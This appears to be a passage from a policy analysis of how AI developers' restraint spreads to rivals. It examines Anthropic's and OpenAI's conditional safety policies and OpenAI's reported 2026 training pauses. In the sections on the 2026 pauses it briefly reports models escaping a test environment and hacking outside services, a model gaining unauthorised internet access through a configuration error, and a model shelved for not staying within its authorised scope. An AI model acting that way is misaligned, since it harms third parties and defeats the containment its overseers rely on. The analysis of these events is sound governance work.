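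Neither of the two promises to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and that version 3.1 of the policy made its freedom to do so clearer (Anthropic 2026, page of policy versions). Anthropic therefore hasn't committed to a response in the situation an agreement's members would worry about most.

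Anthropic justified the change by predicting how others would react. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this had not yet happened. Anthropic thus described its own choices as complements to its rivals' choices and doubted that rivals would pause if it did.

The research centre GovAI describes another explanation for the new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level could force a costly pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic would have had this incentive even with no competitors.

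People also disagree about how much changed. Karnofsky (2026), who pushed for the new version, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. The commenter's point matters more for forecasting, because an analyst who relied on the text in force in January 2026 would have predicted no response to rivals, and that prediction would have been out of date by March.

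### When one careless rival is enough

Most of these clauses depend on the least careful developer near the frontier. Anthropic is bound to match its competitors' overall safety only if it has strong evidence about all of them. If there are four competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each, its chance of getting it for all four is 41%. A fifth competitor would lower that to 33%.

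OpenAI's exception has the same feature. If four rivals raise their safeguards to 10 and a fifth releases a dangerous system with safeguards of 3, OpenAI may still go down to just above 3. An agreement that leaves out one careless developer may therefore draw little response under either clause, however much its members do. The climate leakage formulas don't describe this response, because they depend only on the size of the members' total cut.

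Clauses of this type can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose two developers each promise to adopt strong safeguards once the other has demonstrated them. The upward slope of their reaction functions keeps the safeguards in place once both have them, but if neither does, neither promise applies until one developer moves first. An agreement that includes every developer near the threshold could solve that problem.

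Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry give developers another reason to follow each other. Anthropic proposes that developers protect their models against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to guard against each other, so each new member could make security cheaper for the rest. The saving would be small as long as the most capable attackers, such as state intelligence services, stayed outside.

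All of this depends on evidence that a rival can see. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Members who want to trigger its promises have to show their safeguards to outsiders as well as to each other.

The promises are also easy to withdraw. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of its policy after consulting the trust that oversees the company's mission, and Anthropic only has to publish it by the day it takes effect. Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. It described the first revision as mostly clarifying, but later ones changed capability thresholds and the rules for sharing risk reports with staff. Under OpenAI's framework, a safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

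### What OpenAI held back in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI responded by stopping some research work. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the July attack.

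The largest reported stops were in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI described the first in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The second followed a September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

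| Month | What OpenAI held back | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Other research work | Case by case |
| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | After two weeks, and on 28 August for the largest run |
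| September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Attempts by AI agents to break through its defences | 1 October, after 11 days |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the restart of the largest run and confirms that Astra met the Critical threshold. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause.

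OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as it described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters had reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That reason is internal to OpenAI and could explain the decision without any influence from a rival.

The explanations for the training pauses are similar. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That requirement applies regardless of what rivals do. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new standards. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*,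 chief scientist Jakob Pachocki speaks of the need to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

These accounts suggest that OpenAI would have paused whether or not anyone followed. An agreement that demanded the same pauses would have added nothing, like the pollution treaties that mostly confirmed what countries would have done anyway. Rivals could still have reacted to the pauses, though, and an analyst wants to measure that reaction.

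### Why those weeks don't reveal the slope

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic said it had found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Any caution Anthropic showed afterwards could have been a response to those breaches, to news of the July attack, or to OpenAI's pause. This is the common-shock problem from the studies of environmental standards.

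New laws can also lead several developers to change their practices at once. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. If two companies tighten their safeguards in the month before a legal deadline, the deadline may explain both decisions.

It is also doubtful that rivals knew about the pauses in time. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, in the past tense, so a rival that relied on public statements could have reacted only after that training had resumed. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October, so for up to three weeks outsiders may have been responding to a pause that was already over. This timing is closer to simultaneous moves than to member leadership.

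Even with perfect information, the pauses were too short. In the previous section's example, a follower gains 12.5 points of progress a month, mostly by learning from the leader. The next table shows how much that follower would slow down by the end of a complete halt by the leader.

| Length of the halt | Follower's monthly progress at the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 11.9 points | 5% |
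| 3 months | 9.3 points | 26% |
| 6 months | 6.9 points | 45% |

Over the half month, leakage is about −2.5%, compared with −42% over a year. A rival that reacts to competition instead might speed up, but by a similarly small amount. In the contest example, the members spend 36 and the outsider 24. If the members stop for two weeks of a year and don't make up the time, their spending falls to 34.6 and the outsider's rises to 24.2. The two models predict changes in opposite directions, and nobody could detect either change from outside. The actual cut was smaller, because OpenAI halted only part of its work and may have caught up later.

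Release dates are also poor evidence, but for a different reason. Developers plan releases months ahead, and releases are frequent. Suppose each of five rivals releases a major model once every eight weeks on average, at random times. The chance that at least one does so in any given four weeks is 92%. A rival's release shortly after a pause is therefore almost no evidence that the rival took advantage of the pause.

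OpenAI's release dates are only a loose guide to its pauses. It launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page, five weeks after the September pause ended, and had probably been preparing the product since before the pause. A count of launches might therefore suggest that OpenAI had not slowed down at all, although GPT-6.1 Astra alone would suggest that it had.

Counting public announcements will also make the industry look more inclined to follow a rival's restraint than it is. A company has good reasons to announce a pause, especially after an incident, but no good reason to announce that it is buying more chips to overtake a paused rival.

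### Following in words, in safeguards and in speed

A developer that reacts to a rival's restraint can endorse it publicly, adopt similar safeguards, or cut its own research. A developer gives up little and commits to little by endorsing restraint, so an endorsement provides almost no evidence about leakage. Letting outside evaluators into a laboratory is a real concession, but a developer can do this and still train its next model at full speed.

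Safeguards do slow developers somewhat. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If a developer copied that system and couldn't obtain more chips, 100 units of computing power would support only about 83 units of monitored work (83 × 1.2 ≈ 100), a loss of 17% until it added chips. Stricter isolation also caused OpenAI "great cost and delays", which rivals might avoid by copying methods that OpenAI has already tested.

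The same pledge can therefore have different effects on research. Suppose a member cuts its research from 100 units to 80 and introduces monitoring. If an outsider adopts the monitoring, and this reduces its own research from 50 units to 48, leakage in research is −10%. If the outsider then buys chips to make up the loss and returns to 50, it has still adopted the safeguard, but leakage in research is zero. The world may still be safer, but the adoption of safeguards should be recorded separately from leakage in research.

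Anthropic makes this distinction itself by promising a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard in circumstances where it doesn't promise to delay. An analyst who counts that clause as evidence of a shared slowdown will overestimate the effect on the pace of development.

A decision to hold back a model raises a similar difficulty. In the release model from the previous section, a credible promise not to release lets the other side wait. A developer that shelves a model without saying for how long gives a rival much less reassurance, because the rival may have to compete with that model a month later. The developer may also continue research on its next model.

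### Telling the explanations apart

The case for following rests mainly on developers' written policies. In 2025 and 2026, two leading developers adopted clauses that made their safeguards depend partly on rivals', and Anthropic went further by promising delays in some circumstances. The policies predate the August and September pauses, so they aren't after-the-fact excuses. They show that at least some developers have considered matching each other and are willing to say so.

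The events of 2026 are the main evidence for the view that the developers decided independently. OpenAI gave technical reasons for stopping, resumed when it considered its defences adequate, and expected similar development elsewhere. Anthropic had found breaches of its own. Independent decisions are the simpler explanation, but that doesn't refute the policies, because nobody has shown that the conditions in their main clauses were ever met.

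A third possibility is that rivals quietly used the pauses to gain ground. The contest model predicts this for developers that are behind, and public announcements would not reveal it. Developers' internal plans would help distinguish the three possibilities.

| What to look at | If rivals followed | If each reacted to its own problems | If rivals used the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with no incident of their own | They slow down | They carry on as planned | They speed up |
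| Start dates of training runs, compared with plans made before the pause | Later | Later only where repairs were needed | Earlier |
| When the change begins | After they learn of the pause | After they find a fault | After they learn of the pause |
| What happens when the paused developer restarts | They restart soon afterwards | They restart when their repairs are done | They return to their earlier plans |

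Suppose one developer pauses for three months and gives up 30 units of research. Two others had each planned to do 100 units. One of them had found a fault of its own and did 92, and the other had found none and did 98. Counting both reductions as responses to the pause gives a fall of 10 units and leakage of −33%. But if both would have responded to the pause alike, the developer with the fault cut only 2 units in response and lost the other 6 to repairs. The total response is then 4 units, and leakage is −13%.

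Even −13% may be too strong. The developer without a fault has also heard about the incident that caused the pause, and it may have slowed down because it now considers its own models more dangerous. A stop unrelated to safety, such as a power failure that shuts one developer's data centre for several months, would avoid this problem. It would show how rivals respond to temporarily losing a competitor, but not how they respond to one that has chosen to hold back, which might reassure them or convince them that the danger is real.

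The records needed are weekly computing power by use and dated copies of training plans, and people outside the companies can't see either. Companies do sometimes give outside reviewers access. In October 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which found several new weaknesses. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. To measure leakage, reviewers would need training plans and computing records from several competing companies, dating from before any of them paused.
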